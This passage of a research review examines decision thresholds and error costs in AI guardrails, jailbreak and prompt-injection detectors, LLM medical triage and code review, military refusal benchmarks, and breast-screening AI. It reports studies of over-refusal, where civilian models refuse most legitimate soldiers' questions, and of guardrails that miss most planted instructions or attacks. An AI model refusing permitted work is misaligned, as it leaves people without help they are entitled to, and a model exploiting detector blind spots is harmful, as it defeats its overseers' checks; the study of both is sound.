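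The base rate can change even within intensive care if the designers redefine what counts as one case. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes the third version of MedROAD, which warns hospital staff when a patient is deteriorating. The second version made predictions about whole admissions to general intensive care, and 12.6% of those admissions were positive. The third scores five-minute windows for heart patients, and 4.4% of the windows are positive.

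At the second version's operating point, 42% of its flags were correct. If the designers had kept a threshold with the same true-positive and false-positive rates, that figure would have fallen to about 19%, solely because the base rate changed. They trained a new model instead, and Boulanger warns against comparing the two versions' headline results because the patients and the task differ.

On 5,049 patients held out from the same database, the new model has an AUC of 0.816 and an expected calibration error of 0.001. This error is the average gap between scores and observed frequencies, with each group of scores weighted by its number of cases. When positives are rare, most windows have low scores, and those windows dominate the average. If one window in 200 scored high enough to trigger an alert, and those scores were all 20 percentage points too high, they would add only 0.001 to the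 calibration error. A model can therefore rank cases well and have excellent average calibration but still send poor alerts. This problem would show up in its F1 or positive predictive value at the alert threshold.

The scores may also depend on local habits. Boulanger found that 29 inputs recording how staff documented and managed a patient, with no physiology, reached an AUC of 0.767 by themselves. Removing them from the full model lowered its AUC by just 0.007, so a hospital with different paperwork could drop them with little loss.

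### Guardrails that meet unfamiliar traffic

Guardrail thresholds can miss their targets even when they aren't moved to a new dataset. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested fast models that return a decision score instead of writing text. The six datasets covered moderation, AI agent safety and document filtering. Messoudi and Mansar chose each threshold on one part of a dataset and tested it on another part of it. The target was a limit on the false omission rate, the share of actual positives among the cases let through.

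Thresholds chosen by simple methods broke the limit in about half of the settings. One of these methods treats the score as a probability, which is risky because a model's calibration error can differ greatly between datasets. For the commercial model Jev, it was 0.034 on one dataset and 0.29 on another. A stricter method, which accepts a threshold only if a statistical test supports it, broke the limit in 7.8% of settings. Missing a target on new data is therefore weak evidence that moving the threshold did harm, unless the researchers have allowed for chance.

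In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that flag attempts to get round a language model's safety rules, mostly by examining the model's internal activity. They set each detector's threshold to give 5% false positives on 200 harmless instructions from a curated dataset, then applied the same threshold to 500 harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. The detector they examined most closely flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of those prompts, depending on which of four language models it was attached to. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model had a false positive rate above 5%.

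With only 200 prompts to set a threshold, chance alone could raise the false-positive rate to about 9%, but most combinations had higher rates. When the researchers set the main detector's threshold on equally small samples of real prompts, it produced fewer false positives, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. The distribution of scores among harmless prompts had changed, while the definition of an attack was the same, and the base rate can't affect a false-positive rate.

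Resetting the threshold can fix this, but the detector then misses more attacks. A new threshold set on real prompts brought the main detector's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the average detection rate on the language model Llama 2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a missed attack is compared with a wrongly flagged prompt, which a 5% false-positive budget doesn't take into account. If 1% of prompts are attacks, the new threshold is better on these figures only if a missed attack is less than about 46 times as bad as a wrongly flagged prompt. An operator who restores the 5% rate because the original developers used it is still relying on their judgement of how much each error matters.

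A detector that ranks attacks well overall can still miss most of them when few false positives are allowed. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, the main detector had an AUC of 0.962 on Llama 3 but caught an average of 17.4% of attacks on that model when 1% false positives were allowed.

Some guardrails decide only the cases where their confidence is above a threshold and refer the rest to a person or a stronger model. "Coverage" is the share of cases the guardrail decides itself. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a small guardrail, one with an extra training objective meant to make its confidence more reliable. For each version, they chose a threshold that gave at least 80% coverage on their development data, then applied it to three unfamiliar benchmarks.

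Without the extra objective, coverage on the three benchmarks fell to 34%, 42% and 41%. A team that had planned to review a fifth of cases would have received about three times as many. With the objective, coverage was between 73% and 78%. One benchmark contained logs of AI agents' actions in a new format. In the other two, each case came with its own policy, so what counted as a violation changed as well.

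Even so, most of the trouble seems to have been in the confidence scores. When the two versions had to decide every case, their F1 scores on each benchmark were within about two points of each other on a 100-point scale. The low-coverage version classified about as well as the other, but its confidence scores were much less usable. A lower threshold would therefore have restored its coverage. The low-coverage version also scored higher on the cases it did decide, because it kept only the easier ones, so a service with plenty of reviewers might prefer it.

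The remedy in Pham and colleagues' experiment uses a training objective that penalises overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence, on the grounds that a confident mistake does more harm than a needless referral. That preference would affect the scores a later user receives, but the user could not detect it from the threshold.

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a guardrail meant to stop unwanted instructions from spreading between AI agents. The guardrail compares an agent's email reply with the records the agent has read and flags replies that resemble them too closely. Xiao chose a threshold for each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, that would flag at most 3 of 192 legitimate replies, and the guardrail flagged none. With the same thresholds on new request templates and record formats, it flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from Luna and 69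 of 192 from Sol.

Zero alerts in 192 replies is limited evidence because the replies came from only 24 templates. If all replies to the same template had behaved alike, the result would have been compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 12%. Chance could then explain Luna's 8% but could hardly explain Sol's 36%. The chosen threshold also produced no false alerts in an earlier test, where the new replies shared templates with the old ones. The main test changed both the templates and the record formats, so Xiao can't say which of them raised the scores.

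Raising the threshold further would not have fixed this guardrail. On Luna's replies, it caught 11 of 19 harmful cases at its default threshold but only one at the stricter threshold. Nearly all of the default threshold's false alerts were for replies that closely resembled a record or template because the user had asked the agent to quote or reuse it.

### Scores that no longer rank the right cases

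Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report a more complete failure in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. They studied requests whose safety depends on an accompanying picture. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and unsafe if the food is spoiled. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a larger model's internal activity, on one benchmark and applied them to another. They did this in both directions at four depths in each of two vision-language models, for a total of 16 combinations.

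Each probe had a target false positive rate of 5%. When the threshold was moved to a new benchmark, the actual rate was between 1.7% and 13.6% in one direction and between 55.0% and 79.5% in the other, where the guardrail would have blocked most of the harmless requests. Resetting the threshold with harmless examples from the new benchmark brought the rate to between 4.2% and 5.1% for every combination. Zhang and colleagues measured these rates on the same examples they had used to reset the threshold, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on future traffic.

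The repaired probes caught between 6.4% and 14.4% of the unsafe requests, averaged over the four depths. A probe that flagged requests at random would catch 5%. Even with a threshold chosen using the correct answers, the best average was 14.8%, while probes trained on the new benchmark caught between 34.4% and 88.9%. Changing the threshold does not affect the AUC, which had fallen to between 0.48 and 0.67.

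The likely cause is that the probes had learned to rely on the pictures rather than the requests. Zhang and colleagues found that pictures alone were enough to predict the labels in both benchmarks, so a probe could score well without using the request. The features that marked a picture as unsafe in one benchmark may not have done so in the other. Both the distribution of scores and the relation between the score and the hazard had changed. An operator who reset the threshold and checked only the false-positive rate would have wrongly concluded that the guardrail was working again.

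The meaning of "harmful" changed more clearly in a test of Llama Guard 3, Meta's guardrail model. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model flagged 85% of violations in a small curated set of AI agents' actions, with 9% false blocks. On a benchmark of agent tasks, it flagged only 54% of the instructions that someone other than the user had planted, with 10% false blocks. The model was built to recognise harmful content, but an agent's action, such as sending a payment, can be a violation simply because the user never authorised it, even when the request contains nothing harmful.

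The figures are rough because the samples were small. The curated set contained 60 actions, and the benchmark had 35 planted instructions, of which the model flagged 19. A standard 95% interval for that detection rate runs from about 38% to 70%. Ray also gave the model only the text of each instruction, without the earlier steps that might have revealed where it came from. Llama Guard output only "safe" or "unsafe" in this test, so the results cover one operating point rather than a range of thresholds.

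Xiao shows why a better threshold might not be enough. In 64 pairs of cases, the task, record and proposed reply were identical, but a policy outside the text allowed the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. Any rule that always gives the same answer to the same text gets exactly half of these cases right. A system that could read the policy got all of them right. The pairs show that recalibrating a score can't always recover missing information. They don't show how often such ambiguity occurs, because Xiao built them to prove the point.

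### From benchmarks to live use

Benchmarks usually contain a far larger share of harmful cases than an ordinary service would expect, which can make a target meaningless. In the datasets used by Messoudi and Mansar, between 44% and 67% of test cases were positive, and one of their main targets was a false omission rate of at most 15%. If 1% of a service's messages were harmful, a system that let everything through would meet that target with a false omission rate of 1%. Operators often do not know what share of their live traffic is harmful, so they may be unable to calculate what a benchmark's positive predictive value or F1 would become on their service.

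The choice of harmless examples matters just as much. Half of Xiao's legitimate tasks involved heavy copying, which is why false alerts were so frequent, and Xiao says the rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for real email. The prompts in Tehabsim and colleagues' study came from real users, but an automated system had labelled one of the two sets as harmless. Neither set represents the customers of a particular bank or hospital.

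A benchmark that scores each decision separately also leaves out what happens after a block. Ray ran an AI agent through 949 simulated episodes, including banking, travel and office work, with and without a second model that blocked any action it scored at 0.5 or higher. This gate blocked 78% of the agent's actions. Attacks became much rarer, but the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without the gate, so the drop in completion from 26.4% to 16.3% brought no safety benefit. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, 5 attacks succeeded only when the gate was in place, because blocking one action changed what the agent did next.

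None of these experiments included people's responses to blocks. The researchers kept the old thresholds on purpose, whereas an operator who saw a quarter of harmless prompts blocked would probably hear complaints and investigate. Missed cases draw fewer complaints. When Llama Guard was applied to agent tasks, its detection rate fell by 31 percentage points while its false-block rate rose by only one, so an operator who relied on users to report wrongful blocks would have had almost no warning.

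## Experiments on the error trade-offs built into language models

The guardrails and image classifiers in the previous section produce scores, and somebody sets a threshold on them. A language model that advises people on whether to go to hospital usually produces only text. Nobody chose a threshold for that advice, but the model's answers still trade missed emergencies against needless hospital visits.

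### Why a recommendation implies a threshold

Suppose a hospital gives a model 1,000 patient descriptions and asks whether each patient needs emergency care now. The model can err by answering "no" for a patient who needs care or "yes" for one who doesn't. How often it makes each error determines its true-positive and false-positive rates, which together make up its default operating point. No operating point is neutral, because each suits some cost ratios and base rates better than others.

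A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it may answer only HIGH or LOW, it answers HIGH when that word is more probable than LOW. This comparison works like a threshold, but the probability of the word HIGH is not the patient's probability of being ill. It can also depend on how cautious the medical advice in the training text was, which answers people rewarded in later training, and how the user worded the question. Each of these can shift the point at which the model switches from LOW to HIGH, even if no one has considered a cost ratio.

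Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, measured the defaults of four models that anyone can download. They turned the records of 768 women in a public diabetes dataset into short descriptions with eight items each, such as age, glucose level and number of pregnancies. Each model rated each woman's risk of diabetes as HIGH or LOW. When the prompt didn't mention costs, all four leaned towards HIGH. The last column of the table applies the measured rates to a clinic where 10% of patients are positive.

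| Model | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Share of HIGH answers that are correct at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98% | 72% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 51% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95% | 62% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 53% | 16% |

Liu and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal activity. The probes ranked patients by risk about equally well in all four models, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.83, similar to those of conventional classifiers on these data. Much of the spread in the table therefore probably comes from the risk level at which each model's answer changes, not from how much information about the patient's risk the model contains.

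Replacing one model with another can therefore change the error trade-off without anyone deciding to. If the clinic swapped Llama-3.1-8B for Qwen-2.5-7B, then among every 1,000 patients, 100 of them positive, it would find 10 more of the positive patients and wrongly flag 189 more of the negative ones. The swap is an improvement only if a missed case is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

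### Stating the costs in the prompt

One remedy is to tell the model how costly each error is. Liu and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt that gave one of 11 cost ratios, ranging from a miss being 20 times as costly as a false alarm to the reverse. They used three equivalent wordings of the sentence.

A model that used this information correctly would move towards HIGH when the cost of a miss rose from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, and towards LOW when the cost of a false alarm rose by the same amount. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing did both, and these were the two larger models with the original wording. Both models failed when the same information was worded differently. With the original wording, the higher cost of a miss moved 99.9% of patients towards HIGH in Llama-3.1-70B, and the higher cost of a false alarm moved 78.6% towards LOW.

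In most of the failures, a larger number pushed the answer in the same direction whichever error it applied to, so the models were reacting more to the number's size than to its meaning. With one paraphrase, Qwen-2.5-32B moved towards LOW as misses became more costly. The count of 2 depends somewhat on the ratios used, because Llama-3.1-70B also moved in opposite directions under the paraphrases when the researchers compared ratios of 10 and 2 instead of 20 and 2.

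The information had nonetheless reached the models. A probe of their internal activity could identify perfectly which error the prompt had made more costly, at least in the early stages of processing. This result is weak evidence on its own because the probe could have been detecting the different wording of the two kinds of prompt. Stronger evidence is that the direction of the costs was still readable at the stage where the patient's risk also became readable and the answer began to form. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models represent both risk and costs but fail to combine them. They observed the activity without altering it, so they can't show that this failure causes the wrong answers.

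These results are a poor guide to the best current systems, because the models are older, were tested on one small dataset, and had to answer without first reasoning in writing. The results still show that a hospital can write a cost ratio into a prompt and see the answers change, but not get the trade-off it asked for.

### Small models that contradict their own estimates

A wrong decision can come from a bad estimate of the risk or from a bad use of that estimate. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues separated the two in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026). They took 10 cases from each of 20 public datasets, in areas such as finance, medicine, education and equipment failure, and described each case in prose. One case was a student who had passed none of nine first-year courses. Without mentioning costs, they asked each model for the probability that the student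 would drop out, and averaged five answers.

Then they started a new conversation with the same evidence and added the cost of each error. For instance, unnecessary support would cost 100, and failing to support a student who dropped out would cost 1,000. Under the threshold rule, support is then worthwhile once the probability of dropping out reaches 1/11, or 9.1%. The model had to give a probability and a decision together. The experiment used five pairs of costs, each presented in eight ways, including as insurance, bets and plain ratios of losses.

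The researchers tested six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, all small enough to run on local hardware. When they asked for a bare answer, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability given in the same response, compared with the half expected from a coin toss. The larger models did hardly any better.

The probabilities also shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation, when only the stakes changed. This undermines the method of stating a probability and then applying a threshold. If a model raises its estimate because a miss would be serious, and the user lowers the threshold for the same reason, the error cost is counted twice, as happened in the earlier example of the hospital that received a class-weighted model.

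In a further test, half the prompts replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant detail, such as how long the support session takes. Without both costs there is no threshold, so the right response is to name the missing cost and make no decision. When giving bare answers, the models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Always replying that the information was complete would have scored 50%. Models like these will therefore seldom warn a user who forgets to state the costs.

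Asking the models to reason in writing before answering greatly helped the more capable ones. The decisions of the largest Gemma model and the two larger Qwen models then contradicted the stated probability only 5% to 8% of the time. The smaller models still erred in 15% to 50% of cases, whether they reasoned in writing or were given a worked example.

### What fine-tuning repaired

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned each of the six models to repeat the estimate it had given before it was shown any costs, and to take the action that this estimate implied. The table gives the results for models trained to produce short answers.

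| Ability | Before training | After training | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on its own estimate | 25% to 50% of decisions wrong | Fewer errors in every model and every test | 16% to 43% wrong when costs came in an unfamiliar type of presentation |
| Keeping the estimate steady | Shifts of 16 to 24 points | Shifts of 2 to 12 points | Shifts two to three times larger in unfamiliar subject areas |
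| Noticing a missing cost | 11% to 43% correct | 85% to 99.7% correct | 12% to 27% of decisions wrong when no cost was missing |

The decision rule carried over well to new subject areas. For five of the six models, the error rate in areas absent from training was within 3 percentage points of the rate in familiar ones. The rule carried over much less well to new ways of describing the costs. For example, a model that had learned from insurance problems and ratios of losses did worse when the same costs appeared as a bet.

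Training on written calculations gave the most coherent decisions overall, with fewer than 2% wrong for three of the models on familiar presentations. But when training left out a whole type of presentation, three models did worse than they had by reasoning in writing before any training. A developer who fine-tunes a model to account for error costs therefore can't assume that it will do so with a customer's wording.

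One model also struggled to learn to check whether the costs were complete and make the decision at once. The researchers got better results by fine-tuning a separate copy for each job. The first copy stopped incomplete cases and passed the rest to the second. For five of the six models, this arrangement handled 88% to 99% of cases correctly from start to finish.

All of this training aimed to make the model's actions coherent with its own estimates. A model can achieve this perfectly and still harm people if its estimates are wrong.

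### The ChatGPT Health test

The best-known example of a possible misplaced default comes from ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. OpenAI soon reported that about 40 million people a day were using it for health information. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 short cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, for 960 responses in all. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether somebody played down the symptoms, and obstacles such as a lack of insurance, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution. Three doctors had set the correct level of urgency for each case.

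The system rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. In one asthma case, its explanation identified early signs of respiratory failure, but it still advised waiting. It handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well.

A threshold set too high for emergencies could explain this, but not the errors at the other end of the scale. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the system also rated 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent than they were. A general preference for avoiding needless care would have pushed those ratings down, not up. The answers seem to have drifted towards the middle of the four-level scale. One of the journal's reviewers, in the published *Peer Review File* (2026), thought the distribution of the training data was the likely cause of both errors. If so, this is a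 case of inherited base rates, though the reviewer was giving an opinion and not reporting a test.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 52% figure also comes from only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The system responded to 16 versions of each case and made errors in 33 of the 64 responses. Of those errors, 28 were in the asthma cases, where the system's usual mistake was to advise seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who checked a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department at once.

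In the original test, the system had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used either the original clinical wording or a version that sounded more like a patient, and asked for either a letter or a free-text answer.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers within the accepted range, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low, four cases |
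|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than 6 points, while the rate for emergencies tripled. On the four emergency cases, every free-text answer counted as an error told the patient to get seen the same day, and many added that the patient should go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high or the symptoms returned. The two language models that graded the free text had to give each answer a single letter, and they chose the one for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The difference may therefore come partly from the grading and partly from the advice, and the researchers say their design can't fully separate the two.

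In an earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, which used their own asthma case, the format had the reverse effect. Three models chose the emergency option in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter and in 100% when they could answer freely. The first version of the paper concluded that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. After the larger experiment, the researchers withdrew the general form of that claim.

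They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results neither confirm nor overturn its error rate. But the results do mean that a default operating point depends on the question and answer format as well as the model. A company that puts a tested model in a new interface, such as one with four buttons instead of a text box, should expect the old error rates to change.

### Newer models with stated costs

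Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used the same triage cases to test whether mistakes came from failing to recognise emergencies or from the trade-off between errors. They tested 18 configurations of six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were at or near the frontier in mid-2026. Each model gave a probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, a yes-or-no recommendation. The researchers compared the two to estimate the cost ratio that best explained the recommendations.

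Their main analysis covered the 64 responses to emergencies and 512 to clear non-emergencies. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and needlessly referred about 10% of the non-emergencies to hospital. The three larger models caught between 94% and 100% of the emergencies and needlessly referred between 12% and 28% of the non-emergencies. Even a model at the worse end of both ranges would do less harm than ChatGPT Health on these cases if a missed emergency is more than about 3 times as bad as a needless referral.

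All the models ranked the cases well, with AUCs of at least 0.95, so Yamin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to implicit preferences. Those AUCs again depend on just four emergency cases in 16 versions each. On a broader set of 1,248 responses, with uncertain cases counted as emergencies, the AUCs were between 0.86 and 0.94.

The explanation fits ChatGPT Health less well than the larger models. The service reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, and needless referrals did not increase. This is good for patients, but lowering a threshold usually increases needless referrals too. The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates should have allowed at the same false-positive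 rate. They also could not reproduce the product, because its instructions and safeguards are not public.

Without stated costs, the 18 configurations behaved as if missed emergencies were the worse error, but how much worse varied widely, even within one model when the user changed the amount of reasoning. A hospital that reduces a model's reasoning to save money may therefore change how many emergencies it misses.

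The models Yamin and colleagues tested responded to stated costs much better than the older models Liu and colleagues had tested. With seven cost ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed the stated costs closely over most of that range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning barely responded to large changes in the stated costs.

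In their paper on small models, Yamin and colleagues describe frontier models as "imperfect but fairly coherent decision-makers". The triage results support this, since in most configurations a single threshold on the model's own probabilities reproduced between 80% and 100% of its decisions. This test was easier than the one for small models, because the researchers chose the threshold afterwards to fit the decisions, while the small models had to apply a threshold implied by the prompt. Both sets of results show that reasoning before answering matters a lot, and some of the gap between small and frontier models probably comes from whether the model had room to do the calculation.

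### Costs that change the estimate

A code-review experiment gives more reason for concern about recent models. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026), four commercial systems judged 720 patches (proposed changes to a program), two for each of 360 reported software problems. One patch in each pair had passed the project's automated tests and the other had failed. The systems, which could not run the tests, had to state the probability that a patch would fail and then accept or reject it.

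Kudum and colleagues varied the base rate and the error costs separately. When the prompt gave the general failure rate as 10% instead of 50%, the average estimate fell by 9 to 24 percentage points. A drop was correct, but this one may have been too small. The base-rate formula would lower an estimate of 50% to 10%, although estimates close to 0 or 100% would move less.

Error costs should not affect the probability, because they give no information about the patch. The researchers compared prompts in which both errors cost the same with prompts in which accepting a bad patch cost 10 times as much as rejecting a good one. The second kind of prompt also stated the resulting threshold of 9.1%. In the table, the loss is the average cost per pair of patches, with rejecting a good patch counted as 1. Rejecting every patch would give a loss of 1.

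| Reviewer | Average change in the estimate, in points | Change beyond that between identical prompts | Loss from the reviewer's own decisions | Loss when the 9.1% threshold is applied to its equal-cost estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8 | 2.0 | 2.55 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 16.9 | 6.8 | 2.48 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 3.74 | 1.08 |

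Most of the variation in the estimates was random. Two runs of an identical prompt differed by 10 to 13 points, so the error costs account for only 2 to 7 points, and for DeepSeek even that could be chance. An average shift of a few points can still lead to bad decisions when the threshold is as low as 9.1%. In a controlled comparison, three of the four systems lowered their failure probabilities by an average of 7 to 10 points when the cost of accepting a bad patch rose. These lower estimates cancel some of the extra caution that the lower threshold was supposed to bring.

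All four systems did worse than a rule that rejects every patch, even though the decisions of Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5 were consistent with the stated threshold and their own estimates in 88% to 98% of cases. The small models' decisions were not coherent in this sense. Mistral sometimes gave the exact threshold from the prompt as its estimate. When the accompanying evidence suggested that a patch was fine, it did this in 37 of 80 cases, compared with none of 80 when the prompt did not contain that number.

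Applying the high-cost threshold to the estimates from the equal-cost prompts reduced the loss for every system, which shows that the cost information had harmed the estimates. The procedure still accepted at most 2.25% of patches, too few to make a useful reviewer, because the systems could not predict test failures well enough to justify accepting more at that threshold. The best estimates, from GPT-5.5 with no costs in the prompt, had a Brier score of 0.22, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time on these evenly split patches.

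That weakness may explain some of the contrast with the triage study. Recent models distinguish most of the triage cases easily, so a modest error in an estimate seldom changes the decision. In code review, the evidence is weak and small shifts matter more. The triage researchers also obtained the probability in a conversation that never mentioned costs, while the code reviewers saw the costs first. Kudum and colleagues likewise recommend keeping costs out of the probability estimate and having ordinary software apply them afterwards. Frontier models seem to apply a stated cost ratio far more reliably than small ones, but the ratio may also influence any probability they give alongside it.

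### Refusals in military use

A model's decision to refuse a request also reflects a default trade-off, and armed forces that adopt a civilian model adopt its refusals too. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* tested 34 models on a veterans' benchmark of 221 questions that soldiers might realistically and often ask. The veterans chose questions that a model was likely to refuse, but refusal rates still varied widely. The highest was 98.2%, and the lowest among the general-purpose models was 25.8%, for DeepSeek R1.

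These figures are high partly because of the choice of questions. In the same paper, every general-purpose model refused a smaller share of 1,500 variations that language models had written from the veterans' questions. Command R+'s refusal rate fell from 81% to 30%. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how often a soldier would meet a refusal in ordinary daily work. The researchers also work for a company that develops military models and so has a commercial interest in showing that civilian ones are unsuitable.

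EdgeRunner 20B, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that the company tuned for military use, had nearly the same refusal rate as the original. The original refused 97.0% of the veterans' questions and the tuned version refused 96.7%. But the RefusalGuard experiments found that fine-tuning on harmless material weakened refusals. A developer therefore can't predict from the purpose of the fine-tuning how it will affect the operating point.

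*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations. Most of the models, including leading commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, never refused to answer, and the one that refused most often did so on 1.7% of questions.

The two benchmarks give very different results even for the same model. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions and none of those in *ARMOR 2025*. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest refusal rate of any general-purpose model on the veterans' benchmark and the second-highest on *ARMOR 2025*, at 1.3%. The difference comes mainly from the questions. The veterans looked for topics likely to trigger a refusal, whereas Johns and colleagues asked what the rules permit and reviewed their questions by hand to avoid violence. They also counted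 any answer other than A, B or C as a refusal, so a few of the refusals they recorded may be formatting errors. A military subject alone is evidently not enough to make these models refuse, and a buyer who looked at only one benchmark would badly misjudge what the product will do.

Both benchmarks treat every refusal as an error. Neither includes requests that a military model ought to refuse, so they measure only false positives, and a model that answered everything would get a perfect score for refusals. Johns and colleagues say they want calibrated refusals, which would distinguish lawful requests from prohibited ones, but measuring that would require a benchmark with both kinds of request.

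The high refusal rates can be read as the result of a misplaced threshold. A public chatbot can't identify who is asking. Suppose that 1 in 100 members of the public who ask a certain question intend harm, and that helping one of them is 200 times as bad as refusing an honest user. The chatbot should then refuse whenever the probability of harmful intent is above about 0.5%, so it should refuse this question. If only 1 in 10,000 soldiers who ask the same question on a secure network intend harm, the model should answer. Refusing a soldier may also do more damage than refusing a member of the public, which would raise the threshold. A model that still refuses soldiers as it would the public has inherited a base rate, and possibly a cost ratio, that no longer applies.

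On the other reading, the developer wants the model to refuse no matter who asks. A company may not want its product to help with certain kinds of violence at all, or may worry that a more permissive copy will spread beyond the customer it was made for. A refusal is then correct given how the developer weighs errors, and the near-identical refusal rates of gpt-oss-20b and EdgeRunner 20B would show that the limit survived adaptation, as the developer might have hoped. A later section considers whether a supplier should be able to impose such a limit on a military customer.

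The measurements alone don't show which reading is correct, and the answer may differ between models. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the veterans' questions with reasoning off and 83.3% with it on, and a developer is unlikely to have deliberately chosen such different limits for one model. But the model may have applied the intended policy more thoroughly when reasoning. A better test would put the same questions to a model with and without credible information about who is asking and why, and compare the refusals with the developer's published rules.

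## Field studies of medical AI in new hospitals and populations

In an experiment, researchers choose what differs between the old setting and the new one, but when a hospital installs a medical AI product, its patients, machines and consequences of error may all differ from those in the old setting. The best field evidence comes from studies of software that reads breast X-rays, predicts sepsis or looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. An old threshold can fail in a new hospital because similar patients get different scores, because the disease is more or less common there, or because errors have different costs. Most of the studies measured changes in scores well. They recorded base rates but could seldom isolate their effect, and almost none measured the costs of errors.

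### A preset threshold in Scottish breast screening

In British breast screening, two readers examine each woman's X-rays (mammograms) and a third settles disagreements. If they suspect cancer, the service recalls the woman for further tests. Researchers in Aberdeen ran Mia, a commercial AI product, on the records of 55,916 screening visits in north-east Scotland from 2016 to 2019. Mia gives each visit a score from 0 to 1, and its maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had preset the recall threshold at 0.1117.

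At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the women in the test data, while the service had recalled 5.0%. Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, so the problem was the threshold. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from several manufacturers' machines, including the maker of the Scottish machines, but nobody had evaluated it on that model of machine.

Kheiron then used data from the Scottish service to calculate a local threshold of 0.2938, which exposed a second problem. On four of the five X-ray machines, Mia's recall rate jumped when the machine's own software was upgraded. Monthly recall rates were 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrade and 23.8% to 38.6% after it. Mia itself had not changed, and the first human reader's recall rate hardly moved. Kheiron therefore supplied two thresholds, 0.2712 for images from before the upgrade and 0.4319 for those from after it. The table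 shows the results for 45,444 visits, in which routine screening had found 303 cancers.

| Who or what decides | Cancers flagged, of 303 | Other women flagged | Recall rate | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 298 | 21,631 | 48.3% | 1.4% |
| Mia, two local thresholds | 277 | 5,619 | 13.0% | 4.7% |
| First human reader | 261 | 2,185 | 5.4% | 10.7% |

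The local thresholds avoided 16,012 needless recalls and missed 21 more cancers, or about 760 recalls avoided per extra cancer missed. A service that regards a missed cancer as 1,000 times as bad as a needless recall should have preferred the preset threshold to the local ones, despite its high recall rate. The true ratio is probably lower than 760, because the count leaves out interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Mia flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers at the local thresholds and must have flagged at least as many at the lower preset one.

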